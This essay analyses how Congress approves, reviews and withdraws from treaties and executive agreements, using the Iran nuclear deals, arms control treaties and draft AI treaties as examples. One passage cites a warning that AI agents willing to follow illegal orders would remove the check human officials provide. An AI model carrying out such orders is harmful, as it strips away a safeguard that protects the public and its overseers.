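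In the 1990s Congress passed a law requiring any amendment to the ABM Treaty to go through the treaty-making process, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*. The Clinton administration negotiated a memorandum to replace the Soviet Union with four successor states as parties to the treaty and promised to submit it to the Senate, but never did. Bush could withdraw from the treaty without the Senate's consent, even though a president needed that consent to amend it.

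Senators were aware of this gap when they approved New START. In a declaration, which did not bind the president as the conditions of their approval did, they said they expected him to consult them before withdrawing from the treaty or extending it. They did not ask for a vote. Joe Biden agreed a five-year extension with Russia that took effect on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The original text provided for an extension, so he did not need new consent from the Senate.

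A stronger American rule on withdrawal would not have saved New START, because Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The danger of quickly leaving an AI treaty would depend on what the parties had given up. A country that stopped accepting inspections could let them resume later, but if it trained a far more capable model after leaving, rejoining the treaty would not undo the advance. Legislators might therefore want to require a vote at home and also a long notice period in the treaty itself, which would bind both governments.

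### Protection or obstruction

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the best evidence that the Senate can improve an agreement. In the treaty, signed in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Many senators doubted that seismic instruments alone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. They called for on-site monitoring, and the Senate did not vote on the treaty. The two countries accepted on-site monitoring in new protocols signed in 1990, and the Senate then consented. Woolf reports that most analysts thought the protocols gave the United States more confidence that it could verify compliance.

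The delay did less harm than it might have, because both governments promised to observe the limit in the meantime. Defenders of the two-thirds rule can also argue that it forces a president to win support from both parties, and that negotiators who expect a hard vote will pay more attention to verification. Judging by its record, the Senate does not seem to reject treaties casually.

However, improving the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took nearly 15 years, and an AI agreement would probably be useless long before then. The Senate also may not have been solely responsible for the improvement, since the Soviet Union became much more willing to accept inspections in the late 1980s. A treaty signed at that time might have had good verification from the start.

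The strongest evidence of obstruction comes from treaties that had majority support. New START won 71 of 97 votes, but the administration had spent months bargaining with senators whose votes it would not have needed if a simple majority had been enough. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, more than four years after the United States signed it. Supporters had postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they were unsure of reaching two-thirds. A third of the Senate can cause such delays without persuading anyone else that the treaty is bad.

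The problem is worse when two legislatures are each waiting for the other to act. Bunn described a "logjam" of arms control treaties in the Russian parliament and the US Senate in the late 1990s. Russia, for instance, ratified the memorandum on the ABM Treaty's successor states only on condition that the United States ratify related protocols, which it never did. A pact between the United States and China would be less likely to stall in this way, because China's legislature is unlikely to defy its government.

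Presidents look for ways around the Senate when it blocks a treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control by a Pen and a Phone* (Koplow, 2015) proposed ways for the executive branch to carry out parts of the test ban without ratification. Koplow acknowledged that each was inferior to the Senate's consent and would achieve only some of what the treaty would. The observance of SALT II shows that such measures can work for a while, but the next president can usually reverse them.

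Replacing the two-thirds rule with ordinary legislation would in practice reduce the Senate votes a president needs from 67 to 60, not 51, because the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. The president would also have to win over the House. A guaranteed vote like the one in trade law would remove the 60-vote requirement, but senators would have to agree to give it up. They might be more willing to do so for an agreement with a fixed end date, like the one they were asked to approve in 1972, than for a permanent limit on American forces.

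## The Iran nuclear agreements: review by Congress before a deal takes effect

Report-and-wait review gives legislators a set time to stop an agreement before the executive carries out some or all of it. It falls between a vote of approval, which New START needed, and a report after the fact, which the Case-Zablocki Act requires. Congress has used it for arms sales and civilian nuclear exports since the 1970s. In 2015 Congress extended it to agreements on Iran's nuclear programme, because President Barack Obama planned to make one without asking for a vote.

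### What the 2015 Act requires

The rules are in U.S. Congress' *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), which Obama signed on 22 May 2015, while the talks were still going on. Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress:

1. the full text, with every annex, side agreement and related understanding;
2. a report from the Secretary of State on how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance, on the assumption that Iran might use any means of concealment the agreement did not expressly prohibit;
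3. the president's certification that the agreement meets American aims on nuclear proliferation and does not endanger national security.

Congress then has 30 days to hold hearings and decide what to do. It had 60 days for an agreement submitted between 10 July and 7 September 2015, apparently so that the August recess would not take up most of the review period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*.

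The president may not relieve Iran of any sanctions that Congress imposed by statute until the review ends. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, this ban continues for 12 days while the president considers a veto, and for another 10 days after a veto. Including the five days for submitting the agreement, the ban could last up to 57 days, or 87 in the summer of 2015.

If Congress does nothing, the president can lift sanctions once the review ends, as far as other laws allow. A resolution of approval lets him do so sooner. A resolution of disapproval, if it becomes law, bars sanctions relief but does not cancel the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). The bar would probably end a deal anyway, because sanctions relief is Iran's main reason for making one.

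The Act covers political commitments as well as binding agreements, so a president cannot avoid it by choosing a less formal document, though he might by leaving the deal unwritten. When the Biden administration was considering an informal arrangement with Iran, the law professor Jack Goldsmith (2023) wrote in *Can Biden Sidestep Congress on an Iran Nuclear Deal?* that the administration had a plausible but not conclusive argument that the Act did not cover unwritten deals. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI raises the same difficulty under the Case-Zablocki Act.

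### Why a majority cannot block a deal

Until *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress could stop the executive more easily by using legislative vetoes, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives had overruled them. The Supreme Court held that such a resolution changes people's legal rights and is therefore legislation, which both houses must pass and the president must have a chance to veto.

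Molly Nixon (2026) points out in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that Congress had given presidents powers on the condition that it could veto their use, and that presidents often kept those powers after the veto was gone.

After *Chadha*, Congress can disapprove an agreement only by passing what amounts to a law. A president will normally veto a law against his own deal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Under the 2015 Act, 34 senators can therefore save a deal that everyone else in Congress opposes, whereas the same number can defeat a treaty.

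A resolution of disapproval may not reach the president. The Act does not exempt it from the filibuster, so 41 senators can prevent a final vote.

### The 2015 deal under review

On 14 July 2015, Iran, the United States and five other powers announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The administration sent it to Congress on 19 July, so the 60-day review applied and ran until 17 September. Secretary of State John Kerry and other cabinet members defended the deal in public hearings.

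Some opponents argued that the review had never properly started. *SRES 251*, a resolution proposed in the U.S. Senate that year, stated that Obama had failed to send Congress the entire agreement. The complaint concerned confidential arrangements between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors. The administration said it did not have them.

Republicans controlled both houses and opposed the deal. On 10 September the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, now their party's Senate leader, voted with the Republicans (Everett 2026, *A Trump deal with Iran would likely get a vote in Congress*). The next day the House voted 269 to 162 to reject a resolution approving the deal. Majorities in both houses had now opposed it, but neither was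 large enough to override a veto. Obama never had to use his veto because the filibuster blocked the disapproval resolution in the Senate.

The review did not delay the deal, because Iran had to act first. Iran shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The United States and the European Union suspended their sanctions only after the IAEA confirmed these steps in January 2016, according to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*. The review had ended four months earlier.

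### Would a treaty have lasted longer?

The 2015 Act also gave Congress a continuing role. The president had to report possible serious breaches within 10 days. Every 90 days, he also had to decide whether he could certify that Iran was complying and that sanctions relief remained justified. If he did not certify, party leaders had 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. Senators could not filibuster that bill, although they could filibuster a resolution of disapproval.

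President Donald Trump declined to certify in October 2017, saying that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Republicans still controlled both houses, but their leaders let the 60 days pass without using the fast procedure. Trump himself withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance.

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement that Congress had not approved. Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite* notes that Republicans also argued that Obama's deal should have gone to the Senate as a treaty, and what later happened to the deal seems to support them.

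Presidents leave treaties too. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty without a vote, and Trump left the INF Treaty the year after he left the Iran deal. A treaty with Iran would probably have included a notice period, as those two did, so leaving might have taken six months longer, but the president still would not have needed anyone's permission.

Repealing the sanctions laws would have made more difference. Obama had only waived the sanctions, and a waiver lapses unless the president renews it, so Trump could restore many of them by doing nothing. If Congress had repealed the laws, Trump would have needed another legal basis. Emergency powers, which let presidents restrict trade with a foreign country, would have provided one for many sanctions, but he would have had to draw up the sanctions again.

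The case for using a treaty is stronger politically than legally. To win two-thirds of the Senate in 2015, a deal would have needed more than a dozen Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it, and that support would have made it harder for a Republican president to abandon. But Obama could not get those votes for the deal he had, and Iran might have refused a deal that could win them. The realistic alternative was therefore probably no agreement. The United States stayed in the deal he made for less than three years, during which Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium.

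### The Islamabad memorandum

The next agreement came out of the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 14 June Trump announced a memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran had signed electronically.

The Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding has 14 points on three pages. It declared an end to military operations and allowed 60 days, until 17 August, to negotiate a final deal. The United States promised to begin lifting its naval blockade immediately and to issue waivers for Iranian oil exports. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons, and agreed not to change its nuclear programme during the talks. The two sides also agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, by a method they would settle later.

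Senators learned of the deal from Trump's announcement. The next day John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said he did not know enough to judge it and doubted that colleagues who followed Iran closely knew much more (The Spokesman-Review, *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*). The government released the official text on 17 June (Treene, Liptak and Salem, *US releases official agreement with Iran. Read the 14-point text*, 2026). Congress received its copy on 18 June, the day after Trump signed the memorandum by hand (Arab News, *White House sends text of interim US-Iran agreement to US Congress*, 2026). CBS News reported that officials briefed congressional leaders by telephone that day (cited in Iran International, *White House details US-Iran memorandum to Congress*).

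Congress thus had the text within five days of the announcement, which met one requirement of the 2015 Act. But Hollis notes that it was unclear whether the White House had sent it under that Act or under the Case-Zablocki Act. This mattered because only the 2015 Act would have frozen sanctions relief, and the freeze would have lasted until 18 July.

### The argument over the waiting period

Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) reports that, before the text came out, Republican leaders were moving towards the view that the memorandum was only an agreement to negotiate and so did not yet require review. Senator Josh Hawley called it "a template for further negotiations". Tim Kaine, a Democrat who helped write the Act, thought the need for review depended on whether the text settled anything about the nuclear programme.

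Before it had seen a text, the Congressional Research Service thought the administration could plausibly argue that the Act did not cover an "agreement to agree", though Congress might have wanted to review even that before a president lifted sanctions in return.

The text included immediate commitments as well as a promise to talk. In Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*, Jack Goldsmith pointed to Iran's promises not to build nuclear weapons and to leave its programme unchanged. He thought the administration's best argument might be that Congress had meant the Act only for Obama's deal, but the Act's main provisions cover any nuclear agreement with Iran, and it has no expiry date. Everett also reports that Senate Republicans had warned President Joe Biden that the Act would apply to any deal he made. On the published arguments, Goldsmith is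 right that the Act covered the memorandum.

The administration relied on a different opinion, a memo from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Vice President JD Vance said the memo had made officials "quite confident" that they could temporarily lift sanctions without going to Congress, according to Semafor's *Can the US waive sanctions on Iranian oil?*. The administration had not published the memo by July, so legislators could not check its reasoning.

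The Treasury issued a licence for Iranian oil sales on 21 June, or 22 June by some accounts. Just Security's *Decoding the Treasury Department’s Actions on Iran* explains that the licence rested on emergency powers, and that the State Department gave no public sign of waiving the separate sanctions Congress had imposed on Iran's energy trade. Government lawyers might therefore argue that the licence gave no relief from statutory sanctions. That would be a narrow reading, because the Act also bars the president from otherwise limiting the sanctions or refraining from applying them.

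Hollis and Orde Kittrie, also a former State Department lawyer, wrote in *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Congress had apparently also not received the verification report, the president's certification or the side papers. Vance had spoken of "gentlemen's agreements" with Iran, some of them oral, and the envoy Steve Witkoff had reportedly mentioned a letter inviting inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites. Hollis and Kittrie's agreement on the law is more persuasive because they disagree about policy towards Iran.

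Kittrie observed in International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that the president would have had to certify an adequate framework to prevent military use of Iran's nuclear programme, even though the memorandum had almost no provisions for verification. The requirement would have been useful because it would have forced the administration to explain how it meant to fill that gap.

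Just Security's article on repeal makes the best case against waiting for Congress's review. It argues that the Act left Trump to choose between breaking the law and risking a return to war by withholding the immediate sanctions relief he had promised. It recommends repealing the Act, or at least allowing sanctions relief during the review.

This objection is serious, because the Act has no exception for emergencies. But the freeze applied only to sanctions, so Trump could still have stopped the fighting and lifted the blockade at once. His negotiators knew about the Act, or should have known, and could have offered oil waivers that would start after 35 days. Iran might have rejected that offer, particularly after the Americans had attacked it twice during negotiations, but nobody has shown that the negotiators proposed it.

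Prompt sanctions relief did not save the memorandum either. On 7 July, after Iran had struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz and the United States had responded with air strikes, the Treasury revoked the oil licence and gave companies until 17 July to wind up their transactions. The licence therefore began and ended within the 30 days in which the Act would have prohibited it, so if Trump had waited for that period to end, he would never have issued it. Companies had been wary of relying on the licence, partly because it did not cover dealings with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who have a large role in the oil trade.

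The two sides missed the 17 August deadline. By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the deal on its original terms, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). In early December the strait remained in dispute and an American naval blockade was in place. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister still called the memorandum an "available basis" for talks on 5 December.

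### Arms sales and nuclear cooperation

Congress has more experience with report-and-wait review in two older fields, arms sales and nuclear exports. The president must formally notify Congress of a major arms sale and wait before going ahead. The United States needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the buyer's government before it exports reactors or nuclear fuel, and that agreement must also go to Congress before it takes effect.

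| Agreement | Waiting period | What Congress must do |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear agreement | 30 days | Pass a law to stop sanctions relief |
| Major arms sale | 30 days, or 15 for close allies | Pass a law to stop the sale |
| Nuclear cooperation on standard terms | 90 days, not counting long recesses | Pass a law to stop the agreement |
| Nuclear cooperation with an exemption from those terms | The same | Pass a law to approve the agreement |

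Congress has never stopped an arms sale by enacting a resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. In response, President Ronald Reagan dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. He vetoed the resolution, and the rest of the sale survived because the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

Unlike the Iran Act, the law on arms sales lets the president skip the waiting period in an emergency. In 2019 the Trump administration used this exception for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, citing the threat from Iran. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, and Trump vetoed them. An emergency exception therefore needs a definition of "emergency" or a short time limit, so that a president cannot use it to avoid an unwelcome debate.

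The rules on nuclear cooperation are more promising because an agreement's content determines whether Congress must approve it. An agreement that meets a list of conditions on inspections and the use of nuclear material takes effect unless Congress blocks it. If the president exempts a country from any of the conditions, Congress must approve the agreement, as it did with India's in 2008. This gives negotiators a reason to meet the conditions and lets legislators concentrate on the exceptions.

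Legislators can also use a waiting period to add conditions to an agreement, not only to accept or reject it. In 1985 Congress approved an agreement with China under this review, but barred nuclear exports until the president certified China's conduct on proliferation, which no president did until 1998. Whether that was careful oversight or a lost opportunity depends on how much China changed its conduct to obtain the certification.

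### What a losing majority gains

A review gives legislators documents and time they would otherwise have to request as a favour. In 2015 they had the text of the deal and its annexes for two months and could question its negotiators. In 2026, Meeks, Smith and Himes, the senior Democrats on the House foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees, had to write to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask when the administration would comply with the law.

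Misztal (2026), in *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable*, argued that Congress should review the memorandum even though it probably could not stop it. A vote is also somewhat useful to the other government and to companies considering long-term investments. They could see from the 2015 votes that most of Congress opposed the deal and that a new president could end it. According to Just Security's article, this was harmful because the Act weakened American negotiators and did little for serious oversight. But the warning was accurate, and Iran had good reason to want it before dismantling equipment.

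Votes that cannot stop a deal may also exaggerate the opposition to it. In September 2015, members could vote against the deal knowing that it would probably survive. Two years later, Congress could have restored sanctions through a procedure that prevented a filibuster, but its leaders did not use it. Some members may have concluded by then that leaving a working deal was worse than never joining it, but others may never have wanted to be responsible for ending it.

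The greater weakness is that nobody can easily make a president wait for Congress's review. Goldsmith thought a lawsuit over the oil waivers would probably fail, because few people could show that the waivers had caused them harm a court could remedy. Congress could pass another law, but the president could veto that too. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so a new deal with Iran would face a more hostile Congress. They still could not block it, because they will lack the votes to overcome a filibuster or override a veto on their own (Anderson 2026, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*).

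A similar law for AI agreements would work best where an agreement depends on something Congress controls. For example, legislators could freeze the relaxation of export controls on advanced chips. The AI OVERWATCH bill would apply a version of arms-sale review to chip exports. Legislators could not use a freeze to enforce the Shenzhen understanding, because it requires no licence, waiver or payment. For agreements that require one of these, Congress could adopt the nuclear cooperation rule and require its approval whenever the president departs from conditions it has set in advance, such as a workable way to check the other side's compliance.

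## Proposals for AI treaties: who would be consulted and who would approve

Researchers have drafted several treaties to limit frontier AI, though no government has adopted one. The drafts cover chips, training runs and inspections in detail but include little on how a country would agree to be bound. The omission is understandable because the drafts were mostly meant to show that limits could work. But some of them would let officials change the limits after legislators had approved them, so the lack of an approval procedure affects what legislators would be voting for.

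### A draft for Washington and Beijing

The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to be catastrophic if anyone builds it with present methods. The agreement has 15 articles, which the United States and China would adopt first and other countries could then join. The parties would ban the largest training runs, put large clusters of AI chips under inspection and forbid some research.

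MIRI's *Summary* lists the subject of each article, and none deals with signature, ratification or entry into force. Yet two provisions depend on the date of entry into force. The three years until the first review conference run from that date, and a stricter limit applies to any further training of models that already exist on it.

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents its text as a starting point written by people who "are not policy experts". It suggests that ratification "might not be so hard" once the world is more aware of the danger. The Senate's record gives some reason to doubt this. Senators understood the danger of nuclear war in 1979 and 1999, but many did not believe that SALT II or the test ban would reduce it.

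The draft involves legislatures indirectly. Each country must pass any laws it needs to punish forbidden research, protect whistleblowers and cancel contracts that would silence them. The United States and China would also pay for the new organisation. Congress could therefore refuse to pass the laws or provide the money even if a president joined without seeking its approval, though the country would already have made an international commitment.

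The amendment rules are more troubling, because an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can amend any article by consensus. The Council must send the other parties the proposed change with an explanation, and they may suggest changes of their own, but it does not need their agreement. A parliament in Japan or Brazil would therefore be approving a text that the United States and China could later change. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer countries have to agree. Under the usual rule of treaty law, however, an amendment does not bind a country that has not accepted it.

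The United States would have a veto. But the president would presumably choose the American member of the Council, so one official could approve an amendment that would ordinarily go back to the Senate.

Under the draft treaty, any party may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently. American presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress, but leaving the ABM Treaty did not oblige any company to give up its property. If a president gave notice under this draft, American firms could lose most of their data centres, so legislators would have more reason than usual to insist on a vote before withdrawal.

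The draft also allows parties to sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, including in countries that never joined, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. It does not mention national approval for using force. Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president cannot treat a treaty as permission to fight unless Congress has passed a law specifically granting it, so the Senate's consent to the agreement would not authorise a strike. The North Atlantic Treaty avoids confusion on this point by leaving each member to carry it out under its own constitutional processes, and an AI treaty could copy that clause.

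MIRI sketches a gradual path to adopting all this, beginning with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The two governments would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only after that. The early steps could all be non-binding instruments, so legislators might not vote until officials had settled the main ideas, though there would be plenty of time to brief them.

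MIRI has also published its text, with a commentary on each article, before any government has started talks on it, whereas opponents of ACTA had to wait for leaks to read that agreement's text.

### Two shorter proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers would need government oversight to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. AI safety institutes would examine each of these models during development. If they judged a model's risks unacceptable, the country concerned would have to make the developer pause.

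The institutes would also set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it, so a legislature would be voting on a treaty without knowing which models it covered. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed earlier proposals whose thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The recommendations do not cover entry into force, amendment of the treaty, withdrawal or domestic approval.

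The institutes would also need wide discretion over individual models, because nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to certify it as safe. China had no official institute when the proposal came out, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The Chinese government would have to decide which of them could order a pause.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Lennart Finke, July 2026) is mostly about how limits should end. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, such as progress against the risk of rogue AI. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

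A country could also leave early on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less. Four months gives a legislature little time to debate whether to leave, unless it has set up a fast procedure beforehand.

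The paper assumes that China and all 32 NATO members sign, so 33 governments would each follow their own rules on approval. The recommendation gives their legislatures no role. A fixed term would still help them, because approving a limit for five years is less risky, and the new conditions would be a natural occasion for a second vote. Finke acknowledges the drawback that companies could prepare to resume development and concentrate their lobbying on the renewal date.

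| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty | Five-year agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who changes the limits | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | AI safety institutes | The parties, on conditions a new organisation proposes |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice and loss of AI hardware | Not specified | Four months' notice |
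| Legislatures | Must pass laws to carry it out | Not specified | Not specified |

### What a legislature approves when the limits can change

Under MIRI's draft, a technical body can revise the agreement's thresholds unless the United States or China objects. Its director-general can also change them immediately when waiting would create a security risk, but these emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless both countries approve them. The body can also loosen the ban by exempting activities it considers safe.

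A fixed limit on training computation would allow more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep ability constant, a ban that starts at 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years. The size of chip cluster exempt from inspection, initially 16 H100s (a type of Nvidia chip), would have to shrink at the same rate.

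| Years after approval | Training ban starts at (operations) | Largest uninspected cluster (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

If Congress approved the first row, a company planning a run of 5 × 10²³ operations could go ahead with inspectors' permission, but a year later the ban would cover such a run. Soon after the fourth year, the ban would cover every run that the original text had allowed under supervision. Chip owners would face an even greater change. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might own. By the third year, a single chip costing about $30,000 would exceed the limit, and by the fourth, some home computers would too.

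To prevent this, MIRI's draft would ban much of the research that makes training more efficient. Even if the ban cut the yearly gain from threefold to one and a half times, the limits after four years would be about 2 × 10²³ operations and three chips, still only a fifth of what Congress had approved.

One could reply that legislators approved a purpose, keeping new models below a dangerous level, and that officials only carry it out when they lower the limits. This argument is persuasive for the training ban if the treaty states the purpose clearly. It is weaker for the cluster limit, because a legislator could accept inspections of data centres but reject inspections of homes, whatever the purpose. Scher and colleagues themselves call the monitoring of consumer computers morally undesirable.

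The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer, is a useful precedent. Its parties can tighten the schedule for phasing out a chemical already on its list by a two-thirds vote that meets certain other conditions. The change binds all parties six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. Governments agreed an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigeration, in October 2016, and the US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. Six years would be far too long for an AI treaty threshold that needs to fall every year, but it is sensible to let parties tighten existing controls by vote and to require ratification for new ones.

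American courts may not enforce such changes automatically. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for a pesticide were political commitments that judges could not enforce as American law, partly because enforcing them would have raised doubts about letting an international body make law for the United States. Congress would probably have to adopt a lower AI threshold, or authorise an agency to do so, before the threshold could bind companies. If an agency adopted such changes by regulation, Congress could require it to invite public comments on those that were not urgent.

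Legislators need more control over large changes to a treaty than over small ones. For small changes, notice is enough, such as the consultation the Senate required on technical changes under New START. But notice does not let legislators stop a change they oppose.

A waiting period would give legislators more say. The European Union's AI Act already uses one when the European Commission revises the computing threshold above which a model faces extra duties. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can block the revision alone. Congress could not copy this exactly. Under *INS v. Chadha*, it would have to pass a law to block a revision, and a president whose own official had accepted the new threshold would probably veto that law. The delay need not be dangerous, because MIRI's proposed 30-day emergency power would keep a lower limit in effect during a 30-day review.

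A new vote in Congress would be better for large changes. Congress could let officials set the limit for the training ban anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations and require its approval for any limit outside that range. At the threefold rate, the limit would reach the bottom of the range after about two years, so each Congress would vote on it roughly once. The range should be measured from the figure Congress last approved. Otherwise officials could move the limit as far as they liked in small steps.

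Congress could impose this rule without rewriting the treaty. American law already bars the government from accepting certain changes at the International Monetary Fund, including a change in the US quota, unless Congress authorises them. A similar law could require the American member of an AI council to veto any change outside the approved range until Congress had voted. China would know about the restriction before it signed. The law would need to guarantee a vote, as trade promotion authority does, or a committee could block an urgent change by doing nothing.

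Raising a training limit deserves more caution than lowering it, because a mistaken increase may let somebody train a dangerous model that no later vote can remove. A company that loses time and money to a mistaken reduction can still train its model later. Large reductions could therefore take effect temporarily while Congress considers them, and large increases could wait for its approval.

Legislators would also need to see the evidence. Under MIRI's draft, detailed results of tests on new models stay secret unless the director-general thinks releasing them may reduce the chance of human extinction. But the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments everything it has. Congress could approve the treaty only if its committees get access too, with the same precautions it uses for intelligence.

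### The bills in Congress

Some legislators want Congress to act before there is a treaty to approve. On 22 September 2026, Representatives Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, an independent, announced a bill on coordinating AI safety with China, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Officials were already discussing an incident channel that week, but Liccardo and Kiley wanted to go further and establish binding safeguards that each country could verify.

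The Indian news agency IANS reports that the bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate on model testing, independent audits, incident reporting and ways to check compliance. It would remove legal barriers to narrowly defined talks between American and Chinese safety experts. It would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing institute, to work on common standards with experts from companies, universities and civil society. Those experts could not share trade secrets or sensitive security information. Liccardo argued that technical work has to begin before political leaders can negotiate usefully.

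The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress on the negotiations every month, which would give legislators chances to object before anyone signed. This would improve on the Case-Zablocki Act, which gives Congress no right to hear about talks in progress. The value of the updates would depend on whether they included drafts or only a list of meetings.

IANS does not mention a vote on the final agreement. A law directing officials to negotiate binding AI safeguards with China would give a president a much stronger claim to advance congressional approval than the Obama administration had for ACTA. If Liccardo and Kiley want Congress to approve the final agreement, the bill should state that directing the talks does not authorise the president to conclude an agreement. The president might also ignore the instruction to negotiate, since Justice Department lawyers maintain that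 Congress cannot order talks.

The bill's immediate prospects are poor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills the House Science Committee approved in July had reached the House floor. Their sponsors had split up a 269-page draft because as many as eight committees could have claimed jurisdiction over part of it. Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. A law to carry out a broad AI treaty would involve many of the same committees, which is another reason to agree on a timetable before the treaty arrives.

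The AI OVERWATCH bill would give Congress 30 days to examine a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China or certain other countries. Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto, as with arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and his committee approved it by a large majority the next month.

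Mast's export bill could affect an AI treaty. MIRI's draft agreement offers countries access to AI hardware as a reason to join, and China might ask for American chips in return for accepting inspections. Under the bill, legislators could examine that concession when the government issued the export licences, even if they had never voted on the agreement. A Chinese negotiator would reasonably want to know about that review in advance.

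Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, has proposed a related domestic check: requiring Congress to approve major government deployments of AI. He has also warned that AI agents willing to follow illegal orders would remove the protection that human officials provide when they refuse. His argument is not about treaties, but requiring approval for deployments could still help with an informal promise like the Shenzhen understanding, which may have no text for Congress to review. Congress would vote on what the American armed forces may do with AI, however the president had described the promise to China. Voting on every software update would be unworkable, and it would be difficult to define which deployments are major.

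### Asking the public directly

Some proposals would involve the public as well as its representatives. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Many prominent AI scientists signed it. The statement would require public support to lift the ban but not to impose it. That is defensible if superintelligence, unlike a ban, would be irreversible, but people who lose work or useful technology because of a ban may feel they should have been asked too.

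The statement does not explain whose support counts or how to measure it. Polls are an obvious method, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* found useful data on public support for limits in the United States and Britain and little from most other countries. MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* reports that researchers and civil society groups at a United Nations event made a similar demand, calling on governments to prioritize public participation.

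Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, proposes an open treaty-making assembly modelled on the convention that drafted the US constitution in 1787. That precedent only partly supports his proposal, because the delegates met behind closed doors and went well beyond their instructions to revise the existing articles of union. The public gave its consent only after the drafting was finished, when the delegates published the whole text and voters in almost every state elected special conventions to accept or reject it.

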